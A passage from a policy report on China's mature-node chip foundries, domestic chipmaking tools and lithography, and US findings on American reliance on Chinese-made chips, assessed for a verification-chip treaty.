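### Nexchip, smaller foundries and foreign-owned fabs

Nexchip, China's third-largest foundry, started in 2015 as a partnership between the city of Hefei and the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. Hefei is home to a large flat-screen maker and wanted a local supplier of display driver chips, which still provide most of Nexchip's revenue. The company can process roughly 130,000 wafers of 300mm a month. Powerchip supplied the original processes but now holds only a minority stake.

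The table lists other foundries that could make at least some logic. The bottom four fabs belong to Taiwanese companies.

| Foundry | City | Who controls it | Wafer size | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexchip | Hefei | Hefei city government | 300mm | 40–150nm |
| Huali Integrated Circuit | Shanghai | Shanghai city government | 300mm | 22nm and 28nm |
| CanSemi | Guangzhou | Chinese investors, including local government | 300mm | 55–180nm |
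| XMC | Wuhan | Chinese state-backed investors | 300mm | 40–65nm, much of it memory |
| TSMC | Nanjing | TSMC (Taiwan) | 300mm | 16nm and 28nm |
| TSMC | Shanghai | TSMC (Taiwan) | 200mm | 130nm and older |
| UMC | Xiamen | UMC (Taiwan) | 300mm | 28–90nm |
| UMC | Suzhou | UMC (Taiwan) | 200mm | 110nm and older |

The four Taiwanese-owned fabs in China can probably process about 400,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about a tenth of the 4.23 million that the OECD counts as China's mature logic capacity. They meet only grade 1 of the independence scale. China's government could seize them, and most of their staff are Chinese, but their process recipes belong to companies in Taiwan. The government would have little reason to rely on them, because SMIC and Huali also offer 28nm.

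SMIC, Hua Hong, Nexchip and the Taiwanese fabs account for about 2.4 million of the OECD's figure of 4.23 million. The rest belongs to smaller foundries and integrated device manufacturers, and includes mixed fabs that the OECD counts in full.

### How China built the capacity

In 2014, China's government published a plan for the chip industry and set up a national investment fund, called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan and a third in 2024 with 344 billion. The three total roughly $100 billion, although the money also goes to memory, equipment, materials and chip design.

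The Big Fund usually buys shares in a fab company alongside the city where the fab will stand, while SMIC or Hua Hong contributes the rest of the equity and runs the plant. For example, the first phase of SMIC Jingcheng in Beijing was to cost $7.6 billion, of which $5 billion was equity. SMIC put up 51% of the equity, or about $2.55 billion, and the Big Fund and a Beijing city investor supplied the other $2.45 billion. Loans could cover the remaining $2.6 billion. SMIC thus controlled the project for a third of its cost, and the city got jobs and a supplier for its electronics firms.

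SMIC North began production in Beijing around 2015, Nexchip in 2017, and Huali's Fab 6 and TSMC's Nanjing plant in 2018. Hua Hong's first Wuxi fab and SMIC South both started in 2019. SMIC announced its four big mature-node projects between 2020 and 2022. Hua Hong's Fab 9 started up around the end of 2024, and 中财网's *华虹宏力量价齐升超预期 12英寸扩产加速兑现* (2026) reports that tools are arriving at the next building, Fab 9B. Some local projects failed completely, including HSMC in Wuhan, which promised a huge 14nm fab and collapsed without selling a chip.

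At the end of 2015, SMIC could process about 280,000 wafers a month (in 8-inch equivalents), a quarter of its present capacity. The next table shows its more recent capacity growth alongside its sales, spending on plant and equipment, and profit (including the share that goes to partners).

| Year | Monthly capacity at year-end | Wafers sold in the year | Spending on plant | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
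| 2021 | 620,000 | 6.7 million | $4.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2022 | 710,000 | 7.1 million | $6.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 810,000 | 5.9 million | $7.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 950,000 | 8.0 million | $7.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 2025 | 1,060,000 | 9.7 million | $8.4 billion | $1.0 billion |

In 2023, SMIC sold 17% fewer wafers than the year before and its profit halved, yet it spent almost a quarter more on plant. It probably did so partly because it feared losing access to foreign tools. The United States put SMIC on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to listed companies, in December 2020, and tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A month later, SMIC raised its 2022 capital spending plan from $5 billion to $6.6 billion (Reuters, *SMIC reports 35% rise in Q3 revenue, lifts capital expenditure plan*, 2022). In the same results,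 SMIC (2022) reported falling demand and forecast that revenue would drop by 13% to 15% in the next quarter.

SMIC's accounts are consistent with stockpiling machines. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, the value of its plant and equipment grew 2.3 times, while its capacity grew 1.7 times. Some of the gap may be machines stored until a clean room is ready, although newer machines also cost more per wafer and older ones lose book value each year.

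Foreign equipment supply still affects the pace of expansion. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that equipment deliveries were taking longer worldwide, the technology site IT之家 reported in *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱* (2026). He did not expect this to delay the expansion planned for 2026.

### Overcapacity or import replacement

US officials and some American analysts have argued for several years that China is building more mature-node capacity than the market needs. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned in 2024 that massive Chinese subsidies could badly distort the market. These critics fear that subsidised fabs will sell so cheaply that foreign competitors close, as happened with solar panels, leaving other countries dependent on Chinese chips. The US government later made a formal trade finding against China on similar grounds.

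Chinese companies and state media describe the same growth as a response to demand. China has long imported far more chips than it makes, and US export controls have given Chinese customers a reason to find suppliers at home. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes an industry analyst who considers the shift to domestic suppliers unstoppable whatever Washington does. China provided 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 86.2% a year earlier, so SMIC is hardly flooding foreign markets directly, although its chips can still reach them inside Chinese-made goods.

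The evidence for state support is strong. From 2021 to 2025, SMIC spent $34 billion on plant, while its operations brought in only $18 billion. Loans, savings and partners' money covered the difference. The government grants in its accounts are modest, at $223 million in 2025, or 2.4% of revenue. Equity from outside partners, many of them public bodies, matters much more. They owned 39% of the group's equity at the end of 2025, and the group earned only about 3% on its equity that year. Few private investors would have kept paying for new fabs at that rate of return.

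It is harder to show that China meant to drive out rivals. The most suggestive evidence is that SMIC cut its price for a 28nm wafer from $2,500 to $1,500 in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's foundry costs that year averaged $722 per 8-inch equivalent, or about $1,620 per 300mm wafer, so the lower price was probably below full cost. But if depreciation was about 42% of the cost, as it was in late 2026, running costs averaged about $940 per 300mm wafer. A 28nm wafer costs more than average to make, but $1,500 probably still covered the materials, power and wages.

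Any foundry with idle machines has reason to accept such a price, because it has already paid for them. The cut also can't have applied to most of SMIC's business. Its average revenue per wafer fell by only 3% in 2025, from $933 to $907, and it raised 28nm prices by about 10% later that year.

The main rivals of China's foundries are still in the market. Taiwan's UMC used only 79% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 93% at SMIC, so UMC may well have lost orders to Chinese fabs. But UMC's profit more than doubled from a year earlier, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 29%.

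By the autumn of 2026, the Chinese foundries were full and charging more. SMIC's average revenue per wafer was up about 11% from a year earlier, and Hua Hong's was up 8.4%. Nexchip raised its prices by 10% in June. After SMIC's second-quarter results, AnySilicon reported that SMIC had negotiated higher prices where capacity was especially tight. Hua Hong's president, Bai Peng, attributed its record second-quarter revenue to AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). AI servers need many power and controller chips. TSMC has also been moving some of its 40–90nm capacity to packaging for AI processors, which leaves more work for other foundries.

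SMIC's results also contain good evidence of import replacement. In a single quarter, its revenue grew by 26% from computers, 26% from industrial and car electronics, and 18% from connected devices, although Zhao said that overall demand in those markets had barely changed. Zhao attributed the growth to supply chains moving into China and to SMIC's earlier investment in suitable processes. If that is right, much of the new business probably came from foreign foundries. Chinese officials may therefore be counting as replaced imports the same orders that American officials count as sales lost to a subsidised competitor.

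One good year does not disprove overcapacity. SMIC ran at 92% utilisation in the third quarter of 2022, before its sales fell sharply in 2023. According to Evertiq, Zhao said in late 2024 that the industry had significant overcapacity, with utilisation near 70% when 85% would be ideal, and that he did not expect much improvement. SMIC was running at 90.4% that quarter, according to the South China Morning Post, so most of the unused capacity was at other companies. Zhao also said that SMIC was not discussing any new projects, but its spending on plant rose by almost 10% the following year.

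Demand was still uneven in 2026. SMIC's revenue from phone chips fell 8% in the third quarter. In *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, 付 and 王 (2026), analysts at the broker Everbright, saw no basis for raising prices for phone chips or lower-priced consumer chips.

High utilisation can also include wafers that nobody has bought yet. SMIC made 4% more wafers than it sold in 2025, and its stock of wafers grew by 37% to 1.6 million, about two months' sales. SMIC described this as building inventory in advance. The value of its inventory rose again in the third quarter of 2026, from $4.4 billion to $4.8 billion, though these figures also include materials.

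It seems likely that China's government paid for capacity ahead of demand because it wanted a secure domestic supply, and that the AI boom then filled the fabs sooner than most people expected. The added capacity probably hurt foreign foundries between 2023 and 2025, whether or not anyone intended it. The next downturn will be a better test of overcapacity, because SMIC and Hua Hong will have more new lines to fill. SMIC's annual report lists "overheated investment and duplicate construction" among the industry's risks. Zhao, however, expects a severe shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

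The timing matters for a treaty because a government that wants fab time during a shortage has to delay other customers' orders. China's government could do this fairly easily as a leading shareholder, and a 19,000-wafer order is small enough that few customers would notice.

### China on the first two independence grades

China clearly reaches grade 1, fabs on its own territory, at every node from 28nm to 180nm. SMIC alone covers the whole range.

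China also reaches grade 2, control by the state or its nationals, across the same range. The United States relies on Texas Instruments for that grade at 28nm, while China has SMIC and Huali, both foundries. SMIC is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and Hua Hong Grace in Hong Kong, but this makes little practical difference. SMIC's headquarters, fabs and engineers are in mainland China, and its largest shareholder, with about 14%, is Datang, a state-owned telecommunications group. SMIC licensed a 45nm process from IBM in 2007, but its engineers have run and modified their own processes for years, so a licensor could hardly stop production by withdrawing permission.

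SMIC owns only part of some of its fabs. This complicates the ownership records but does not weaken national control, because most of the known partners are Chinese public bodies. The ownership structure is also becoming simpler, as SMIC planned to pay 40.6 billion yuan (about $6 billion) for the 49% of SMIC North that it did not own, according to a May 2026 headline carried in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026).

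Engineers from foreign toolmakers still service machines in some Chinese-controlled fabs, and a cautious Chinese relying party would want to supervise them while its wafers were on the line. It could also choose a fab where foreign inspection might be more acceptable. Inspectors would probably be unwelcome at SMIC's Shanghai complex, where SMIC South makes Huawei's processors. SMIC's 200mm fab in Tianjin has no 7nm line to protect, and could make a 130nm or 180nm chip about 1,000 kilometres from the company's most sensitive work.

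## Assessing China: its tools, materials and design software

China meets the first two grades of the independence scale because it controls its own foundries. Grades 3 and 4 depend on the tools and materials inside the fabs. China could probably build and run a small logic line at 180nm or 130nm with no foreign supplier. Lithography is the limiting step, because Chinese companies already sell nearly every other kind of tool for 28nm production. Nobody has publicly shown a complete domestic line at any node, so this estimate is based on current evidence about separate steps.

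### The steps other than lithography

The table follows the order of production. The shares for deposition, lithography, etching and measurement are for 2025 and come from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The other shares are rough estimates.

| Step | Main Chinese suppliers | Nodes in volume use | Share of Chinese purchases |
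|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Empyrean, Primarius | 180–28nm, mostly for analogue chips | 10–20% |
| Masks | SMIC's own mask shop, Longtu | 180–28nm | fabs make many of their own |
| Wafers | National Silicon Industry Group, Eswin | 180–28nm | over half at 200mm, perhaps a third at 300mm |
| Film deposition | Naura, Piotech | 180–28nm | over 40% |
| Photoresist | Red Avenue, Xuzhou B&C | 180–130nm | a few per cent or less for fine layers |
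| Resist coating and developing | Kingsemi | 180–90nm | about 10% |
| Lithography | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) | 180–130nm, on SMEE's account | 18%, much of it for packaging |
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | 180–28nm and newer | over 40% |
| Ion implantation | Kingstone, CETC | 180–28nm | 10–20% |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | 180–28nm | about half |
| Measurement | Skyverse, Jingce | 180–28nm, with gaps | 25% |

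**Design software.** Empyrean's tools cover the whole design of an analogue chip but only parts of the design of a large digital one, and a verification chip is mostly digital. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* proposes moving American design software to servers in the United States, so that the US government could cut off Chinese users at will. That would hurt designers of advanced processors more than designers of a simple security chip. Chinese researchers have used their own open-source package, iEDA, to lay out working chips of up to about 1.5 million gates at 110nm and 28nm. Earl Grey's logic is about two-thirds larger, but not out of reach.

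**Masks.** SMIC can make masks for every node covered in this report, but it mostly uses foreign mask-writing machines and Japanese blanks, which it could stockpile. Chinese laser writers can make masks for nodes of about 90nm and older.

Wafers are a smaller problem at 180nm and 130nm, where China makes most of the 200mm wafers it uses. But TrendForce reports that Chinese industry leaders, in a 2026 journal article, listed silicon wafers, design software and equipment among the areas where the United States has tried to contain China.

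China is weakest in **photoresist** among the materials. Fabs match the resist to the light source. They print the finest layers with a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser at 180nm and 130nm, and with an argon fluoride (ArF) laser at 90nm and below. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, puts Chinese producers' share below 1% for both kinds of resist. Chinese industry estimates for KrF resist are usually a few per cent. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) also puts the share under 1% for the ArF resist that immersion machines use.

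A treaty order would need little photoresist, though. If each KrF layer takes two millilitres of resist per wafer and a chip has ten such layers, 19,000 wafers need about 380 litres. Xuzhou B&C, which started out making the raw ingredients of photoresist, could plausibly supply that. China also imports most of its helium, but a small fab could store or recycle what it needs.

**Etching and deposition** are China's strongest steps. AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers, usually several to a machine, on over 220 production lines worldwide by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). TSMC has used AMEC's etchers at 5nm, so 28nm is well within their range. Naura sells deposition, etching, heating and cleaning tools, and was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by 2025 sales.

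The best evidence that these tools work together comes from YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory. About half of its equipment came from the United States before it lost access to American tools in 2022, and it is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). But flash memory relies more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography, so YMTC's experience applies only partly to logic chips.

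China also has good cleaning tools. ACM Research, which had sales of $901 million in 2025, makes most of its machines in Shanghai, although its parent company is American. Chinese tools for implantation and measurement are weaker. Chinese implanters work at 28nm but receive few orders, and some inspection tools still have no good domestic equivalent. A 180nm or 130nm line could run with simpler inspection, but its operators would find problems later.

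Nikkei found in 2025 that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT both suffered significant yield losses from using Chinese-made tools. Such losses might be ruinous for a car-chip maker, but they are tolerable for a treaty order, because even a 50% yield would less than double the number of wafers needed.

The tools also contain parts from elsewhere. An AMEC vice-president told Yicai (2026), in *国产芯组团亮相工博会*, that the company relied heavily on local suppliers, including for control systems and machined parts, to develop its newest etcher. The heads of YMTC, Naura and Empyrean and a co-founder of SMIC were less confident about the sector as a whole, calling it "small, fragmented, and weak" in 2026.

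### The requirement to buy Chinese tools

Since the end of 2025, chipmakers that add capacity in China have had to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers. The rule is unpublished and is not a law, but companies that need state money and permits can hardly ignore it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials apply it when they approve new plants and expansions, and that companies have to show through their purchase tenders that they will meet it. Officials can make exceptions when Chinese suppliers can't deliver, and they are more lenient with advanced lines.

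A fab can meet the 50% threshold without buying any Chinese lithography machines. Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment, according to Nikkei. If a fab spends that share of its equipment budget on ASML machines, it can still reach 50% by spending two-thirds of the rest with Chinese companies. The rule is therefore likely to advance Chinese implantation and measurement tools before it does much for Chinese lithography.

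### What Chinese lithography makers have delivered

SMEE, a state-backed company founded in Shanghai in 2002, has been China's main lithography developer. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes lithography as still the most stubborn bottleneck in Chinese chipmaking. The table separates what companies have announced from what fabs have tried or use regularly. "I-line" machines use a mercury lamp and suit coarse layers, and "dry" machines have no film of water under the lens.

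| Machine | Light | Finest node | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIES AST6200 | not stated | 350nm | Repeat orders, from a maker of compound semiconductors |
| SMEE SSB800 | i-line | about 350nm | Volume production, according to SMEE |
| SMEE SSC800 | KrF | about 130nm | Volume production, according to SMEE |
| SMEE SSA600 | dry ArF | 90nm | SMEE says mass production; outsiders found no commercial sales |
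| SMEE SSA800 | immersion ArF | 28nm | Announcement only |
| Yuliangsheng and Aishengna machines | immersion ArF | 28nm | Trials in fabs |

The AST6200 is the clearest case of a fully domestic machine. AMIES, which split off from SMEE, says every component and all the control software are Chinese, according to 快科技's *100%自主可控！国产350nm光刻机拿下批量订单* (2026). The machine can print on silicon wafers up to 200mm across, but the customer makes power and radio chips from other materials.

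**KrF machines.** The case for a domestic 130nm line rests mainly on the SSC800. In November 2026, SMEE displayed a model of it at a Shanghai trade fair and said that the SSC800 and SSB800 were both on sale and in volume production (21世纪经济报道, *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相*, 2026). SMEE put the domestic share of key components above 90%. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) also attributes this figure to the company. SMEE also said that several machines had run for long periods at leading Chinese logic and memory fabs. They had processed more than ten million wafers and were available over 92% of the time, according to the company statement that Ma quotes.

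A small fleet could have reached SMEE's total of ten million wafers if SMEE counted each pass through a machine as a wafer, because a wafer goes through a lithography machine many times. A machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 92% of the time completes about 1.2 million exposures a year, so eight machines could reach ten million in about a year. SMEE also did not divide the total between the two models. If i-line machines exposed nearly all of the wafers, the total would be little evidence about 130nm.

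The AI Futures Project reached a much less favourable view in June 2026. It found that the only machines SMEE had ever sold steadily were i-line machines, mostly for packaging. An earlier KrF machine brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. An equipment executive also told Nikkei that one SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's fab.

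SMEE's November statement is newer and more specific, but no fab has confirmed it. The design has some independent support from a December 2025 contract in which China's science ministry agreed to pay about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for an SMEE machine called the SSC800/10, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware lists the machine's resolution as 110nm and its overlay error, which is how far one layer may be out of line with another, as 15nm. A common rule of thumb allows an overlay error of about a third of the feature size, or 43nm at the 130nm node, so the machine should have plenty of margin.

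A small line would need few lithography machines. At 3,000 wafers a month and 25 masks, the line has to make 75,000 exposures a month. A machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour and works 70% of the time can make about 51,000 a month. Two KrF machines and two i-line machines would therefore leave some spare capacity.

The evidence on dry ArF machines, which are used at 90nm, is poorer. SMEE built a prototype of one, the SSA600, in 2011 and said in May 2025 that the machine had entered mass production. The AI Futures Project found no commercial sales and quoted a Chinese executive who in 2023 called domestic lithography equipment "only theoretically usable". None of the models that SMEE described as on sale in November 2026 was a dry ArF machine, though the statement was about a different product line.

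Almost the only evidence of a Chinese lithography machine for 65nm is a government list. In September 2024, China's industry ministry included an ArF machine with 65nm resolution in a catalogue of new equipment that it wanted companies to try. Because the catalogue was meant to find first buyers, it is weak evidence that the machine is used in production.

**Immersion machines.** In 2025, SMIC began testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Most of the parts were Chinese, but some came from abroad (van Gerven, 2025, *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*). The machine can print 28nm chips with single exposures.

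In July 2026, a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started "mass-producing" immersion machines with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), which carried the story. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that fabs were validating them. "Mass-producing" here refers to making the machines, and no public report up to early December 2026 describes a fab using one for regular chip production.

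JP Morgan analysts cautioned that a handful of machines is a long way from high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. Aishengna has published no figures for any of these. UBS expects high-volume production to start between 2028 and 2031, and compares China's position with ASML's around 2004.

Making verification chips requires much less than high-volume production. If a domestic immersion machine exposed 100 wafers an hour, worked only 60% of the time and had to print 12 layers of each 28nm wafer, it could still support about 3,650 wafers a month, slightly more than the small fab in the earlier examples. Five working machines would be ample. An immersion machine can also print the coarser layers of 90nm, 65nm and 40nm chips, so a successful trial would improve China's position at all four nodes.

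But the trial machines are not yet domestic, because many critical components come from Japan, which could stop supplying them. Tom's Hardware reports that delays at the suppliers have held production to about five machines this year.

### The foreign machines already in China

Most Chinese production lines still use lithography machines from ASML, Nikon or Canon. ASML said in 2023 that nearly 1,400 of its lithography and measuring machines were in China. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 imported DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, which looks low unless it leaves out many of the cheaper dry models. Chinese customers spent $10.45 billion on ASML's machines in 2024, enough for about 116 immersion machines at $90 million each. A US congressional committee found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that Chinese companies were buying advanced DUV machines aggressively, because the restrictions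 covered only certain companies. Nikon and Canon machines are common on older lines, but neither company publishes a count for China.

The manufacturers service most of these machines through their Chinese offices. Many of the engineers are local hires, who would keep their knowledge if their employers had to withdraw. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end servicing of immersion machines at SMIC, Hua Hong and three other companies, and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. It had not become law by August 2026.

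In the earlier model of random failures, a group of 100 machines would have about 50 still working after eight months and two after almost four years. Independent engineers already repair some older ASML machines, and many machines are available to strip for parts, which should lengthen those times considerably. A complete loss of support would therefore reduce national output within a year but leave enough working machines to fill a verification order for several years.

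Photoresist would probably run out sooner. Unless domestic resist improved, a Chinese fab at 28nm would have to finish its order before its imported immersion resist spoiled. This would be easy for Earl Grey, which takes only 520 wafers at 28nm, but less certain for the large guarantee processor, which takes 208,000. If SMIC could process 100,000 of those wafers a month, the order would take about two months, and a fab's normal stocks last one to three months.

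### Grades at each node

These grades assume a small order and, like the American ones, no supervised test has confirmed them.

| Node | Grade | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180nm | 4 | SMEE's KrF machine has ample margin, and every other step has a Chinese supplier | Moderate |
| 130nm | 4 | As at 180nm, but closer to the machine's limit | Moderate to weak |
| 90nm | 3 | A domestic machine exists, but its use in production is in doubt | Good for grade 3 |
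| 65nm | 3 | A domestic dry machine appears only in a government catalogue | Good for grade 3 |
| 40nm | 3 | Domestic immersion machines are on trial, with imported parts | Moderate, because of photoresist |
| 28nm | 3 | As at 40nm | Moderate, because of photoresist |

Chinese and outside estimates differ most on the older nodes. If the AI Futures Project is right about SMEE's KrF sales and the November statement exaggerates, 180nm and 130nm would drop to grade 3. The finest fully domestic line would then be at about 350nm, where i-line machines are enough. Even if SMEE's statement is accurate, the grade would remain uncertain because up to a tenth of the key components are foreign. A foreign laser part would rule out grade 4 because it would need regular replacement, but a foreign lens mount might last as long as the machine.

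Sources disagree less about 28nm. Chinese industry leaders have proposed a self-controlled 28nm production chain as a goal for the five-year plan that ends in 2030, and that date is within UBS's range of 2028 to 2031. Both could be too optimistic, since they depend on Chinese suppliers replacing the Japanese parts and on fabs accepting inferior machines while the machines improve.

China's government could find out for itself whether 130nm chips can be made with only Chinese machines, resist and blanks. A few hundred wafers made that way at SMIC's 300mm fab in Tianjin would be enough to qualify a chip.

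## What the US investigations found about reliance on Chinese chips

The United States has enough mature-node capacity for an order of verification chips, but many of the goods its companies sell contain chips from Chinese foundries. US agencies have examined this reliance in an industry survey, a trade case and a national-security inquiry, and Congress has barred federal agencies from buying certain Chinese companies' chips. Only the survey has produced public figures on how many Chinese chips American companies use.

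### The Commerce Department's survey

The Commerce Department announced the survey in December 2023 and launched it in January 2024, according to Supply Chain Connect's *Boosting the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to know how American companies obtain mature-node chips. BIS told the companies it contacted that federal law required them to answer and that it would keep their replies confidential. It released the results on 6 December 2024 (BIS 2024).

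BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* uses data from 97 companies that put chips into their products. These companies had combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion and used about $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world chip sales in 2023. They came from six industries that use many mature chips: aerospace and defence, cars, consumer products, industrial equipment, medical equipment, and computer hardware and services. The table covers only chips that Chinese-owned foundries made in China.

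| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies with some of these chips in their products | 38% |
| Companies with none | 17% |
| Companies that could not tell | 44% |
| Products that contained or probably contained at least one, by sales | 66% |
| Products that companies were highly confident contained none, by sales | 10% |
| Share of all chips, by number | 2.8% |
| Share of all chips, by value | 1.3% |

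Two-thirds of products can contain a Chinese chip even if only 2.8% of all chips are Chinese, because a typical product has many chips. If Chinese chips were spread at random, a product with *n* chips would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.972ⁿ, which is 68% for 40 chips. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, so at that share about 48 would be Chinese.

The share of products that probably contain a chip made in China rises to 84% when chips from foreign-owned fabs there, such as TSMC's, are counted. Less than 1% of sales came from products that companies were highly confident contained no chip made in China.

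The 2.8% figure is based on estimates by companies, and only about a third of respondents had "full" or "fairly high" confidence in what they knew about their chips. BIS compared the answers by level of confidence and found no clear pattern. The Chinese share of chips by value was 1.6% among fully confident respondents, 0.7% among the fairly confident and 1.1% among the less confident.

A bigger weakness is that three companies accounted for over half of the mature-node chips that respondents identified and 80% of the Chinese ones. If those three used exactly half of all the chips, about 4.5% of their chips would be Chinese, compared with 1.1% for everyone else. Surveying different large companies could therefore have changed the result considerably. The figures are also old, and SMIC sold 64% more wafers in 2025 than in 2023, although Chinese customers provide most of its revenue.

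### Why companies could not trace their chips

Virtually all the Chinese-made chips in the survey came from American or European designers that had hired a Chinese foundry to make them, so buyers see a familiar Western brand. A carmaker might buy a dashboard from a parts supplier, which buys the circuit board from an assembler, which buys the chip from a distributor. Only the chip's designer necessarily knows which foundry made it, and the designer may use more than one.

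One respondent told BIS that companies often can't find out who made their chips by asking suppliers. Suppliers may treat their component lists as trade secrets. The respondent's own database had no fields for details such as process node and wafer size, and a distributor was often the official buyer. Taking the product apart may not help either, because chips often carry no visible sign of who fabricated them. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, called companies "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from, according to Kharon's *US Companies Lack Visibility into Chinese-Made Legacy Chip Supply Chains*.

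About a quarter of the products in the survey went into military supply chains, and respondents expected most of those to contain at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. They could name the foundry for only 23% of the military products that they knew or expected to contain such a chip. The Pentagon's trusted suppliers do track their chips, but the rule that requires military programmes to use these suppliers exempts off-the-shelf parts.

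### What the chip suppliers reported

BIS also collected data from 22 organisations that supply chips in the United States, to supplement a 2023 survey of about 200. Three-quarters of the chips that American companies sell come from firms that use no Chinese-owned foundry. The other firms use Chinese-owned foundries for 6% of their production, so these foundries make roughly 1.5% of American companies' chips. SMIC and Hua Hong made 78% of that share.

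Cost was the main reason for choosing a Chinese foundry. Where suppliers could compare prices, 72% of wafers were cheaper at the Chinese foundry, and the median price there was 10% lower. Suppliers also used a foundry elsewhere for 41% of the chips they had made at Chinese foundries, and said no other foundry was available for another 31%. The chips with no other foundry would be only about half a per cent of all the chips American companies sell, but a manufacturer that needs one can't easily replace it.

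Most of this reliance is on analogue chips rather than logic chips. Analogue chips made up 58% of what the suppliers bought from Chinese-owned foundries, compared with 20% of revenue for all chip companies operating in the United States. However, one supplier said it knew of no cost-effective American foundry with enough capacity at 22nm or 40nm, which are nodes that can make logic chips. This fits the shortage of American foundry processes between 65nm and 28nm.

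Suppliers did not expect a sharp shift towards China. Through 2032, 77% planned to increase their use of foundries worldwide, while 32% planned to increase their use of Chinese-owned foundries. Several said that low Chinese prices were already hurting them.

### The Section 301 case

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade policy, respond to unreasonable foreign practices that burden US commerce. Katherine Tai, the trade representative under President Biden, used it to open a case on China's chip industry on 23 December 2024. According to USTR (2024), the agency planned to look first at mature-node chips, including those inside cars, medical devices, weapons and power grids. It also planned to examine silicon carbide wafers, which are used to make power chips.

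To gather evidence, USTR invited public comments and received 26, questioned witnesses at a hearing on 11 March 2025, and studied Chinese industrial plans. China declined consultations under the US procedure.

On 23 December 2025, USTR, by then under President Trump, found that China's "targeting of the semiconductor industry for dominance" was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. According to USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), Chinese authorities had issued more than 100 plans for the industry in 25 years, with over 170 numerical targets. The last published market-share targets were 56% of international sales and 80% of domestic sales.

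USTR gave three reasons for calling this unreasonable:

- The state and the Communist Party control companies closely enough to make the plans effectively mandatory, and they direct money and other advantages to the industry.
- A Chinese company can gain market share only by displacing foreign ones.
- Foreign buyers become dependent on China, which has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need.

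The plans are good evidence of what China's government wanted but weaker evidence of harm, because a foreign company can lose market share in a growing market and still sell more chips. The notice contains no figure for American companies' use of Chinese chips, so the BIS survey remains the better guide to how much those companies rely on them.

The remedy has had no immediate effect on prices because USTR set the new tariff at 0%. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that USTR has to announce by 24 May. The new tariff will be added to an existing 50% tariff from an earlier case about forced technology transfer. If the new rate were 25%, for example, an importer would pay 75 cents in tariffs on a one-dollar Chinese chip instead of 50 cents.

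The new tariff covers 18 categories, including processors, memory, transistors, very pure silicon and chemically treated wafers. It applies to all nodes, though the case began with mature chips. It does not cover finished goods that contain chips, and many Chinese chips reach American buyers inside such goods. US customs officials have generally treated a chip as coming from the country where it was packaged, so a chip made by SMIC and packaged in Malaysia could also avoid the tariff.

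As of early December 2026, USTR did not appear to have changed the rate or the date. It has also decided to keep the tariffs from Trump's first term on about $50 billion of Chinese goods, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*.

A much broader case could add another duty. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that policies on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, burdened American commerce. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), most Chinese goods would face a duty of up to 20%, less an existing duty related to forced labour, while some would face up to 10% and others none. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, and none of these tariffs is in effect.

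### The Section 232 inquiry

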